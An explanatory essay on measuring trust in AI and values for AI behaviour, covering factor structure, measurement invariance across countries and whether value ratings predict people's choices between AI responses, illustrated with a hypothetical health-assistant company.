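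Research on trust in AI most commonly uses a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one working well and the other failing. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said the sky was brown.

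| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.887 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| Trust and distrust as two factors | 0.952 | 0.103 | 0.051 |

Two factors fitted much better, although the RMSEA was still well above the researchers' own limit of 0.06. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, and Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. But as in the alignment scale, one factor contains the positively worded items and the other the negatively worded ones. The researchers acknowledge that the wording could explain the result, but argue that there are good theoretical reasons to treat trust and distrust as distinct.

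They also point to how people felt while watching. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative emotions correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were the opposite of trust, each pair of correlations should differ only in sign. But a tendency to choose high numbers on every questionnaire would also make them differ in size. If positive emotions really correlated at 0.29 with trust and −0.29 with distrust, and this tendency raised both figures by 0.12, the results would be 0.41 and −0.17. An increase of 0.07 would explain the correlations for negative emotions in the same way.

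The overall correlation of −0.70 also combines differences between videos with differences between people. The failures lowered trust and raised distrust for most people, which makes the two scores look like opposites. Among people who watched the same video, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46. So trust and distrust are less closely related between people than the overall figure suggests, though response habits could again be part of the reason.

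Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. A separate trust score for each task would cover that case without treating distrust as a second attribute. Their better argument is that a person who knows nothing about an assistant may disagree both that it is reliable and that it is deceptive. A single score would place this person in the middle, together with someone who has seen it work very well and fail badly.

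To find out whether wording or content separates the items, researchers could write each kind of content both ways:

| | Agreement favours the assistant | Agreement counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The assistant is reliable. | The assistant often fails. |
| Honesty | The assistant is honest with me. | The assistant deceives me. |

With several items in each cell, factors that follow the columns would point to wording or to a general split between trust and distrust. Factors that follow the rows would show that people distinguish reliability from honesty. Adding plain negations, such as "The assistant is not reliable", would help separate the two explanations for factors that follow the columns. These items express a lack of trust without suspicion, so if they load on the same factor as the items about deception, wording is the more likely explanation.

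### Why the number of factors depends on the items

Other questionnaires divide trust in AI differently. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, surveyed a representative US sample and found one factor for trust in the technology's human-like qualities, such as its ethics, and another for trust in how well it functions. Shang and colleagues used pairs of opposite adjectives rather than statements to agree with, and found cognitive trust (in the AI's competence and reliability) and affective trust (an emotional response to it). Yankouskaya and colleagues report a strong one-factor solution for the Trust Scale for the AI Context, a newer questionnaire that Scharowski and colleagues also examined.

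Sun and colleagues found four factors. They started with 63 items from existing questionnaires, some of them about trust between people, and added nine from interviews with users. They gave the 72 items to 1,546 people in China and the United States, then tested a 22-item version on another 1,426. The fit was good, with a CFI of 0.956, an RMSEA of 0.055 and an SRMR of 0.045.

| Factor | Example item |
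|---|---|
| Affective trust | "AI is my close friend" |
| Competence trust | "The AI is reliable" |
| Benevolence and integrity | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" |
| Perceived risk | "The AI is deceptive" |

All the perceived risk items are unfavourable to the AI, so wording may again have helped to form this factor. But wording alone would not easily explain why the factor correlated more strongly with competence trust (0.60 in absolute value) than with affective trust (0.27), since both of those factors consist of favourable statements.

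The items on benevolence and integrity have less in common than the paper suggests. It reports that the factor explains 59% of their variance on average, but its figures for the individual items average 46%. The 59% matches the average for all 22 items in the scale, so it seems to be a running total across factors. People's ratings may therefore depend a good deal on what is specific to each item, such as whether an AI would keep a secret or criticise them in front of others.

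These studies don't necessarily contradict one another about how many kinds of trust exist. A factor appears when several items share something that the other items lack. Sun and colleagues found a factor for closeness because they included items about friendship and emotional support, which Yankouskaya and colleagues did not include. The factors in the company's questionnaire also depend on its items. Its six statements form two factors, but if the company added three statements about cameras and microphones, a dislike of monitoring might emerge as a third factor even though patients' values had not changed.

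Rules for dropping items also affect the result. Shang and colleagues began with 33 adjective pairs and removed six because they loaded on both factors or did not load clearly enough on one. Most of the six concerned good intentions or likeability, including "insincere – sincere" and "malicious – benevolent". Someone may judge an adviser's sincerity from both its competence and its warmth, so items like these could reflect both kinds of trust. Removing them makes the two kinds look more separate than they are in people's minds.

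The loadings also depend on the respondents. If nearly every patient gives the ambulance statement a 5, their ratings hardly vary and can't correlate strongly with anything. The statement would have a low loading, and researchers following a routine analysis might flag it for removal, even though it describes the safety measure that patients support most. Factor analysis analyses differences between people, so it can't show which statements matter most to them.

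Before collecting more data, the company should write several statements for each value, including some that favour the value, some that oppose it, and some about situations that involve no sensors. It should also decide which rival explanations to rule out, and test the two-factor model against them on patients whose answers it did not use to choose the statements. If answers to the safety statements still don't correlate well, the company would do better to report patients' views on ambulances, nurses and sensors separately, because a single safety score would hide the differences between them.

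## Whether scores mean the same in different groups

Suppose the company starts selling its assistant in a second country and adds a safety statement to the questionnaire: "The assistant should tell my doctor if my blood pressure is high." Patients abroad rate it 3.46 on average, and patients at home rate it 3.20. The company concludes that patients abroad care more about safety. That conclusion depends on the fifth premise, that scores are comparable across groups, and patients at home could actually be the ones who care more.

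Let the statement have a loading of 0.8 in both countries. At home, the intercept is 3.2 and the average concern for safety is 0. Abroad, doctors routinely receive such readings, so people agree more readily whatever their level of concern, and the intercept is 3.7. Their average concern is 0.3 lower than at home. The expected ratings are:

Home: 3.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.20

Abroad: 3.7 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 3.46

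The foreign country scores higher despite being less concerned, because the difference in intercepts raises its rating by 0.50 and the difference in concern lowers it by only 0.24.

Measurement invariance would prevent this, because it means that items relate to the latent variable in the same way in every group. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) stresses that invariance doesn't require the groups to have equal scores. Two countries can differ greatly in concern and still have comparable scores, and identical scores aren't necessarily comparable.

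### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels, depending on which parts of the rating equation are the same in every group. For group g, the equation is:

rating = intercept(g) + loading(g) × latent variable + error(g)

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Only the pattern: the same items load on the same latent variables | No scores or associations |
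| Metric | Pattern, and loading(1) = loading(2) for each item | How the latent variable relates to other variables, in unstandardised form |
| Scalar | All of these, and intercept(1) = intercept(2) for each item | Averages of the latent variable |
| Strict | All of these, and error variance(1) = error variance(2) for each item | Averages of the latent variable, and more safely the raw averages |

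Configural invariance means that the questionnaire has the same general structure in both countries. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which give the two countries a common unit. If each extra decade of age adds 0.1 to concern for safety in both countries, but the loading is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, ratings will rise by 0.08 per decade in the first and 0.04 in the second. Age would then seem to matter twice as much in the first country.

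"Unstandardised" means the relation is expressed in the original units, such as points per decade. Correlations are less suitable because they also depend on how much people differ. If the company surveyed only people over 70 in one country, age would vary little there, so the correlation between age and concern would be weaker even if each decade had the same effect.

Scalar invariance also requires a common starting point, which the blood pressure statement lacks. Most studies stop at this level because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, strict invariance makes no difference to comparisons of latent averages. But it can matter for the raw averages that companies usually report, because ratings are whole numbers.

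Suppose people's unseen responses average 4.5 in both groups. A response above 4.5 becomes a rating of 5, one between 3.5 and 4.5 becomes a 4, and so on. The responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other, where they contain more error. If the responses follow a bell curve, the first group's ratings average 4.48 and the second group's average 4.13. The second average is lower because error can push a rating far below 5 but never above it. *Does strict invariance matter?* adds that scalar invariance is enough to compare latent averages when items have several ordered answers, but not when they have only two, such as yes and no.

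### How the test works, and what it can miss

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit the same model in every group, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ. They then require equal loadings, and after that equal intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits each time. They commonly accept each requirement if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

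The test compares items with one another. Suppose the company has three safety statements, each with a loading of 0.8 and a home intercept of 3.2. Average concern abroad is again −0.3, and some of the intercepts are 0.5 higher there.

| Statements with a higher intercept abroad | Average ratings abroad | Average concern implied by each rating if the intercepts were equal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.46, 2.96, 2.96 | +0.325, −0.3, −0.3 |
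| Two | 3.46, 3.46, 2.96 | +0.325, +0.325, −0.3 |
| All three | 3.46, 3.46, 3.46 | +0.325, +0.325, +0.325 |

In the first two rows, no single level of concern can account for all three ratings, so the fit gets worse and scalar invariance fails. In the last row, one level accounts for all three, so the company's data would pass the test. The company would then conclude that patients abroad are more concerned about safety, when they are actually less concerned.

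A shift like the one in the last row is quite possible. The translator might have used a softer word for "should" throughout, or people abroad might agree more readily with statements of any kind. Reverse-worded items would help detect a habit of agreeing, but they wouldn't detect every shared shift.

Passing an invariance test is evidence that the items keep the same relation to one another across groups, but it does not establish that they still measure concern for safety. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) disputes the claim by Leitgöb and colleagues that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures can be compared, and the last row supports Bratt's objection.

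Researchers can also examine one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same level of the latent variable, but from different groups, tend to give it different ratings. One way to test for this is to add the group to the equation:

rating = intercept + loading × latent variable + b × group + error

Here the group is 0 for patients at home and 1 for patients abroad, and b is the difference that remains after accounting for concern. For the blood pressure statement, b is 0.5. This is uniform DIF because the difference is the same at every level of concern. If the loadings also differed, the difference would grow or shrink as concern increased, which is non-uniform DIF. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this method needs fewer respondents than the multi-group test, but the basic version assumes equal loadings, so it can't detect non-uniform DIF.

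### Evidence from questionnaires about AI

On the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4), people rate four statements from 1 to 10. In 2025, Talik, Talik and Grassini compared answers from 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the US. The structure was the same in all three countries. Requiring equal loadings raised the RMSEA by 0.031, about twice the usual limit, but the increase was acceptable once they let the loading differ for the statement about humanity. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered the CFI by 0.025 and raised the RMSEA by 0.060. The scale therefore had partial metric invariance but not scalar invariance, and the researchers advise against comparing average attitudes between the countries.

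Their published averages for each statement show what is at stake:

| Statement | Poland | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI technology in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI technology is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Whether Poland or the UK has the higher average depends on the statement, so it would be unwise to say which country has the more favourable attitude. The US average is at least 0.4 points higher than the others on all four statements, but that lead could still be misleading if something other than attitude raised all the American ratings.

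Talik and colleagues focus on the statement about humanity. They suggest that people in different countries have different ideas of what is good for humanity, and that these ideas may be separate from a person's view of AI in their own life. The Polish wording may also have contributed, because it adds a phrase meaning "brings benefits to humanity".

The intercept problem, though, seems to come mainly from the statement about future use. Americans rated it 1.31 points higher than Poles did, and each of the other statements about half a point higher. People may expect to use AI because their employer has introduced it, whether or not they like it. The samples also differed, since the British respondents came from the online platform Prolific and averaged 40 years old, while a research company recruited the Polish respondents, who averaged 48.

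*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) found problems in a wider range of countries. Its 586 participants in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia watched a two-minute video about facial recognition in China and London. They then rated eleven statements about the technology's competence, benevolence and risks and the protections around it, as well as statements about their overall trust in it. The researchers dropped two of the eleven for performing poorly in some countries.

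The method treats each score as a weighted sum of ratings. For each pair of countries, it checks whether the weights estimated in one would give people nearly the same scores as the weights estimated in the other. Only three of the ten pairs passed for all five scores: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Mongolia with Malaysia.

Some of the seven failures could be due to chance. Each pair had to pass five tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, a pair with no real differences would fail at least one of them 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). We would then expect two or three of the ten pairs to fail by chance, well below the seven that did. The three pairs that passed may still have differences too small for the study to detect, because each country had only 107 to 133 respondents. The researchers also recruited through their own networks and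 local institutions, so it is hard to tell whether the differences are between the countries or between the people they reached.

Stronger invariance is possible. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (January 2026), Oksanen, Osma and colleagues measured how confident people are that they can learn to use AI, comparing 13,796 observations from twelve countries on six continents. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.009, just within the limit of 0.01, so the researchers concluded that the scale had scalar invariance. Strict invariance failed because the CFI fell by a further 0.021.

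This scale had some advantages because its five statements are so similar. All begin "I'm confident in my ability to", and four continue with "learn how to". Answers to different statements correlated at 0.77 to 0.88. A cultural reluctance to claim confidence would therefore probably lower all five ratings, and the test would have trouble distinguishing that reluctance from a real lack of confidence.

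The averages also need to be compared with care because some samples don't represent their countries. On a scale from 5 to 35, Brazil scored highest at 28.7, followed by South Africa at 28.1, and Japan scored lowest at 19.3. Oksanen and colleagues report that the Brazilian and South African samples overrepresented people with more education and better access to digital technology. Even with measurement invariance, meaning that the statements work the same way everywhere, samples skewed like this will not give the average for either country.

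Scores can also differ in meaning between groups within one country. In *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)*, Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues surveyed 605 Peruvian university students. The loadings were equal for men and women, but only some of the intercepts were. By contrast, Oksanen and colleagues found strict invariance across the Finnish samples, which shared a country and a language.

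Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested a later version of Schwartz's personal values questionnaire in 49 cultural groups and found metric invariance for almost all of its values. That supports comparing how values relate to other variables across groups, but it isn't enough for comparing the groups' averages.

These questionnaires measure attitudes to AI, trust in a technology, confidence in learning to use AI or personal values, not views on how an AI should behave, so the company can't assume that the results apply to its own statements. Statements about how an AI should behave may well be harder to compare. Whether an assistant should call a doctor depends on how quickly doctors answer, what they charge and who else sees the message, which vary between countries. Confidence in learning to use AI depends less on such details.

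### Comparing groups when some items differ

If only a few items differ, researchers can let those items have their own loadings or intercepts in each group and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. A common rule is that at least two items must have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, though Leitgöb and colleagues report mixed findings on whether two are enough.

Partial invariance would work for the company if only the blood pressure statement had a higher intercept abroad. The other two statements would both imply an average concern of −0.3, which is the correct value, and the software would estimate it correctly once the blood pressure statement had a separate intercept for that group.

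But suppose that two of the three statements had higher intercepts abroad, as in the second row of the table above. The true intercepts there are 3.7, 3.7 and 3.2. The same ratings would arise if average concern were +0.325 and the intercepts were 3.2, 3.2 and 2.7. The second description looks simpler because only one intercept is unusual, but it puts the countries in the wrong order. The ratings alone can't show which description is true. To find out, the company would have to know something about the statements, such as how doctors in the second country handle blood pressure readings.

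With dozens of groups, few items match exactly across all of them. Approximate invariance allows small differences in every item. In the Bayesian version, researchers assume in advance that the differences between groups cluster around zero, for example with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), so about 95% of them should lie within 0.2 of zero. The method works best when many small differences cancel out. It would tend to pull a difference of 0.5, which is five standard deviations from zero, towards the average and distort the other estimates.

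Another method, called alignment (unrelated to AI alignment), starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses an average and a variance for each group so that the loadings and intercepts match as closely as possible across groups. The criterion tends to leave a few large mismatches rather than many small ones. These choices don't change how well the model fits the data, just as rotation doesn't change the fit in factor analysis.

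Alignment saves researchers from freeing items one by one, but it also assumes that most items are comparable. Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that it should work if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. It can work when more differ, as long as the true description is also the one with the fewest differences. The company's case, with two raised intercepts, doesn't meet that condition.

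### Is non-invariance an overstated problem?

Failed invariance tests are so common in international surveys that some researchers doubt how much they matter. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a main source of non-invariance is the arithmetic of closed-ended scales, which have a lowest and a highest answer. They say non-invariance therefore does not always mean that people in different countries understand the items differently.

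A short calculation shows what they have in mind. If ratings run from 1 to 5 and average m, their variance can't exceed:

(m − 1)(5 − m)

When ratings from 1 to 5 average 3, their standard deviation can be as high as 2. When they average 4.9, it can be at most √(3.9 × 0.1) = 0.62, because nearly everyone must have answered 5. Suppose the ambulance statement has a loading of 0.8 at home, and patients in a very supportive country rate it 4.9 on average. If these patients differ in concern as much as those at home do, the loading there can't exceed 0.62. Metric invariance would then fail even if everyone understood the statement the same way.

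In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) answer that factor analysis can take such limits into account. Its threshold version models an unseen response that can go beyond the highest box on the form. This is a good reply to the calculation above, which treats the ratings as continuous. However, if 95% of patients tick 5, the ratings give little information about how those patients differ, so even the threshold model may give very uncertain loadings.

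Researchers also disagree about whether value scores are scales or indexes. Welzel and colleagues regard them as formative indexes, whose items don't need matching loadings. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel and colleagues don't give enough theoretical reasons for this, or discuss how it would make questionnaires harder to validate. If the company called its safety score an index, the statements would no longer need to correlate in the same way in both countries, but patients abroad would still give the blood pressure statement an extra half point for reasons unrelated to concern for safety.

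According to Bratt, Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over a whole country largely removes measurement error. That is true of random error, but a higher intercept affects everyone's answers in the group, so the company would find the same misleading 3.46 with 300 patients or 300,000. Averaging over statements can help if some intercepts are too high and others are too low.

Welzel and colleagues would judge scores by their relation to other variables instead of by invariance tests. For example, one might expect countries with higher safety scores to have stricter fire regulations, and finding that they do would support the scores. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes comparable scores. Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that using invariance tests too narrowly can mislead, but present evidence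 that biased scores can show the expected relations. Richer countries might have both stricter fire rules and more doctors who monitor blood pressure remotely. The safety scores could then correlate with the fire rules even if richer countries cared no more about safety than poorer ones. Welzel and two of the original researchers restated their case in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), arguing that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of differences between group averages on closed-ended scales.

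Two studies suggest that the practical consequences vary a great deal. Bratt used data on social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 European Social Survey countries. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for approximate invariance, so researchers could have used them to describe differences in trust between these countries, although the averages could make the estimates look too certain.

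*The mismeasure of culture* reports a very different result for a scale that measures how fair people think their society is. Across 30 countries, simple averages and scores from the alignment method correlated at only 0.44. Alignment also reduced the standard deviation of the country scores from 0.70 to 0.14. The simple averages correlated at 0.60 with an index of how well each country is governed, and the aligned scores correlated less strongly. The paper concludes that alignment had removed real differences, since people in badly governed countries have good reason to think the system is unfair.

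That conclusion is plausible, but this was a difficult case for alignment because 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries. The result shows that alignment can give misleading scores when most items differ, but not that the simple averages were accurate.

Bratt found that simple averages and aligned scores agree, but this can't rule out an error shared by both. They would share one if every item's intercept were higher in one country.

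The company could start by leaving out one safety statement at a time and recalculating the difference between countries. If the same country stays ahead every time, no single statement is responsible for the order, as was true of the American lead on the AI Attitude Scale. If the order changes, as it could for Poland and the UK, the company shouldn't rank the countries. The company would still have to consider whether translation or response habits had shifted the ratings of all the statements together.

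### Different values or different meanings

If the company doesn't check for invariance, it can mistake a difference in measurement for a disagreement about values. It might record that patients abroad put more weight on safety, then train the assistant to favour safety over privacy whenever it speaks their language. The assistant would then do so with cameras and bedroom doors as well as blood pressure readings. But in the example, these patients are less concerned about safety than those at home, and their ratings reflect only that they are used to doctors receiving blood pressure readings.

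A failed invariance test may also be a finding about culture. *The mismeasure of culture* points out that these tests became important partly because of concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, for instance for a job or a school. Cultural differences in how people answer are a nuisance in selection, but they may be what someone who studies cultures wants to understand. If the company used safety scores to decide which patients receive visits from a human nurse, an item that favoured one language group would be unfair. If it wants to know what patients in each country expect of an assistant, that item may be one of the most informative on the form.

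Suppose the statement about telling a nurse fits well with the other safety statements at home but has a loading near zero abroad. Patients there might see the nurse as an official who reports to their insurer. Their ratings would then depend on whether they trust the insurer, so two patients equally concerned about safety could give opposite answers. Dropping the statement might improve the model's fit, but the company would lose the evidence that its assistant could frighten people by contacting a nurse.

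The statistics can show which statement works differently between groups, but not why. To find out, Leitgöb and colleagues recommend web probing, which means asking respondents follow-up questions during an online survey. The company could ask a few dozen patients in each country, "Who did you imagine when you read 'my nurse'?" If patients abroad describe someone from the insurance office, a better translation may solve the problem. If they describe the same kind of nurse as patients at home do but consider it shameful to be reported to one, a new translation would not help, because the two groups see the same behaviour differently.

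Countries may not be the right groups to compare, either. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) analysed a survey of 2,105 US adults that included questions about how responsible various uses of AI were. Using a model that sorts people by their patterns of answers and allows for individual response biases, they found four groups with different shared beliefs, ranging from 166 to 1,217 people. A single American average would not describe any of these groups well. If the company's patients are similarly divided, two countries could have different averages mainly because each group makes up a different share of the patients in each country.

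Comparing the countries' views on a single behaviour requires less than comparing their concern for safety. Even if the intercepts differ, the company can learn that patients abroad are more willing to have a doctor told about high blood pressure. Familiarity with the practice is a legitimate reason to approve of it. As long as the translation is accurate and response habits are similar, the ratings of 3.46 and 3.20 can inform a rule about blood pressure readings in each country.

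## Whether ratings predict choices when values conflict

Suppose two patients, Maya and Leon, each give a 5 to the company's five positively worded statements and a 1 to the one about passing sleep data to the insurer. Both score 5 for safety and 5 for privacy. One day at noon, each is still in bed and doesn't answer the assistant, which could switch on the bedroom camera to check on them. Maya would want it to and Leon would not, but the company can't tell this from their ratings, which are identical.

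The difference disappears because they rated each statement separately and reached the top of the scale. Suppose people tick 5 whenever a value has a weight of at least 4 for them. Maya gives safety a weight of 9 and privacy a weight of 5, and Leon does the reverse. If the check adds one unit of safety and costs one unit of privacy, its worth to each of them is:

Maya: 9 × 1 − 5 × 1 = 4

Leon: 5 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −4

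Even knowing the order of a person's values is not enough. Suppose the camera would stay on all afternoon, at a cost of two units of privacy:

Maya: 9 × 1 − 5 × 2 = −1

Maya still ranks safety above privacy, but now she would refuse. To predict her choice, the company needs to know how much privacy she would give up for a given amount of safety, and how much of each is at stake. The sixth premise, that scores predict choices between values, assumes that ratings contain at least some of this information.

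### What a useful prediction has to beat

Criterion validity is how strongly scores relate to a separate outcome they should predict, called the criterion. When the outcome comes later, researchers call this predictive validity. The company's criterion could be what patients choose when the assistant can protect them only by exposing something private.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. If 70% of patients choose the camera, the company can get 70% of its predictions right by guessing "camera" for everyone. Ratings have predictive value only if predictions based on them are right more often than that.

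*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM data to compare how important participants had said it was for an AI to be safe, factual, creative and so on with the 29,347 ratings that 1,396 of them later gave to AI responses. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the task was to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher.

A statistical model that treated everyone alike, using features such as a response's length and relevance, correctly predicted people's choices in 65.8% of pairs. The researchers then tried four ways of adding each person's stated priorities. Accuracy changed by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, so none detectably helped. Like Maya and Leon, 33 people had no relative priorities to add because they had rated every quality the same, but they were only 2% of the sample.

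The stated priorities did contain some information. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text of a response, for example by counting warnings and caveats as a sign of safety. By this measure, people who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded it more (an average effect of 0.08 rating points). When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the effect rose to 0.93 points. It disappeared when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. So people who put safety first do seem to favour models that others find safe. But the effect is small compared with that of length, which the survey did not cover. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with an extra 5.56 points out of 100.

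This was also a weak test of what people do when values conflict. Participants' opinions of the 21 models on different qualities correlated at 0.92 on average, so a model that seemed safe usually seemed factual and creative too. Someone who cared most about safety and someone who cared most about creativity would often have favoured the same response, which would have hidden their different priorities.

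More data about a person may not help much either. Kirk and colleagues trained one model to adapt to each person's PRISM ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants liked the adapted model only slightly better.

### Formats that make people choose

The company could ask patients to compare the statements instead of rating each one separately. Each format gives up some information to gain other information:

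| Format | What the patient does | What the company learns | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Rates each statement from 1 to 5 | How strongly she supports each one | Which she would give up first, if she gives them equal ratings |
| Ratings minus her average | The same, and the researchers subtract her average | Which statements she rates above her others | Her overall level of support |
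| Ranking | Puts all the statements in order | The full order | Her overall support, and how far apart the statements are |
| Best–worst choices | Picks the most and least important statement in each of several small sets | An order and, with enough sets, rough distances | Her overall support |
| Forced sorting | Puts statements into columns with a fixed number of places | A rough order for a long list | Her overall support, and differences within a column |
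| Scenario choices | Chooses between two actions in a described situation | What she would give up in that situation | Her reasons, and what she would do elsewhere |

Subtracting a person's average, which researchers also do to correct for acquiescence, doesn't help with Maya and Leon, because all their corrected scores are 0. The other comparative formats prevent such ties by not letting people agree with everything equally. But a patient who wants all six safeguards can give the same ranking as one who wants none of them. If the company looked only at the rankings, it might build a safeguard that many patients ranked first but few wanted.

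Scores from these formats also depend on one another by construction. The ranks of six statements always add up to 21, so moving one statement up pushes another down. If the ranks of k statements vary equally, the average correlation between them must be:

−1 / (k − 1)

If patients rank six statements at random, the expected correlation between the ranks of any two is −0.20. A negative correlation between the ranks of a safety statement and a privacy statement therefore doesn't show that patients see the two values as opposed. For the same reason, ordinary factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha can give misleading results for rankings.

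Scenario choices come closest to the decisions an assistant has to make, but the value behind a choice is often unclear. Leon might refuse the camera because he cares about privacy or because he thinks it would be useless in the dark. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes methods that estimate people's value rankings from their choices and their written reasons. Where the methods disagreed, two human evaluators read the same material and judged which of two values the person ranked higher. They could also answer "I do not know", since even an explained choice may not show which value the person puts first.

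### When the format changes the conclusion

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked the same people about values in three formats. After exclusions, the participants were 516 people from a sample matched to the US population, 607 crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners. They first picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. They then rated the importance of single values in scenarios such as a clinic's disease predictor or a bank's loan system. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values the developers should prioritise.

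Practitioners picked fairness among their top five values more often than the general sample did, but rated it as less important in the scenarios than the general sample did, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. A developer could therefore use this study to argue that practitioners care more about fairness than the public or that they care less. Both could be true because practitioners gave lower ratings to most values, so they could rate fairness lower than the public did and still rank it higher among their own priorities.

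Women rated all seven values as more important than men did. But their answers differed significantly from men's in only one of the five conflicts, where women were more likely to put safety before transparency. Women may care more about responsible AI in general, or they may use the scale differently. Either way, a developer can learn little from their higher ratings about which value they would put first.

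The three samples mostly agreed about the conflicts too. They tended to put privacy before performance and fairness, and safety before autonomy and transparency. The only significant difference was between crowdworkers and the general sample, on the choice between performance and fairness. The direction of that difference is uncertain because the paper's text describes crowdworkers as less inclined towards performance, while its regression shows the opposite. With only 140 practitioners, the study could also have missed moderate differences between them and the public.

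People's priorities also changed with the situation. They favoured performance over fairness for the disease predictor and film recommendations, but fairness over performance for loans and advertising. No single ranking of the two values would predict all four results.

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) surveyed language models. The eight models with the most consistent answers picked the same top five values as the practitioners. Safety was on the list in 98% of runs, and performance was not among the five. When the models rated the importance of values in the scenarios, though, performance came first and safety second to last. Five of the eight consistently rated every value as very or extremely important. The models then prioritised software requirements, and their priorities did not consistently match their earlier answers. These models all date from 2024, but the results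 show that agreement with a human group in one format may not carry over to another.

### Sorting statements instead of rating them

Forced sorting is the basis of Q methodology, which British psychologist William Stephenson developed to study people's viewpoints. Q methodology groups people who sort the statements similarly and treats each group as sharing a viewpoint, whereas ordinary factor analysis groups the statements.

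Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people in 22 countries sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Each outer column held eight statements and the middle one held 28. Everyone's average score is therefore 0, even if they tend to agree with most statements.

The researchers found three viewpoints, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The first was closest to the views of 22 people, the second to those of eight and the third to those of five. Leaving out any one person barely changed the viewpoints. But the sample was small and chosen for variety, so it can't show how common each viewpoint is in the general population.

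Twelve language models then ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two settings for randomness. Some were very consistent, and Qwen3-32B gave the same ranking every time. But GPT-5.1's rankings at the less random setting correlated with one another at only 0.47. Consistency didn't make a model's priorities more human, however. The median correlation between a model's average ranking and the human viewpoint it resembled most was 0.14, and the highest was 0.33.

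Their main measure of similarity to humans is harder to interpret. It depends on how a model's rankings vary from run to run, so Qwen3-32B received no score. The human results come from differences between people, and a model's random variation need not follow the same pattern as human disagreement, even if its usual priorities are quite similar to people's.

Forced sorting doesn't remove the effect of wording either. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different versions correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other, though with just three runs per version. They say their method measures the structure of values and was not designed to predict moral decisions in real situations. Someone who has to rank privacy below safety among 140 statements, for example, might still refuse the camera.

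### Predicting choices from specific criteria

Ratings can predict choices when both concern the same case. The best evidence for this comes from a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026 and that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal*. They recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked four AI responses. They then rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could write and rate criteria of their own. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and one of its criteria was that the answer should give arguments on both sides. After the researchers removed unusable material, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained.

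A response's score is the sum of the contributions from the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This gives widely rated criteria more weight, but one person's strong opinion can still count as much as a milder opinion shared by many. For example, a criterion that 16 people gave an average rating of 5 contributes 5 × 2 = 10, and one that only its writer saw and rated 10 also contributes 10. The researchers also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt and counts them equally.

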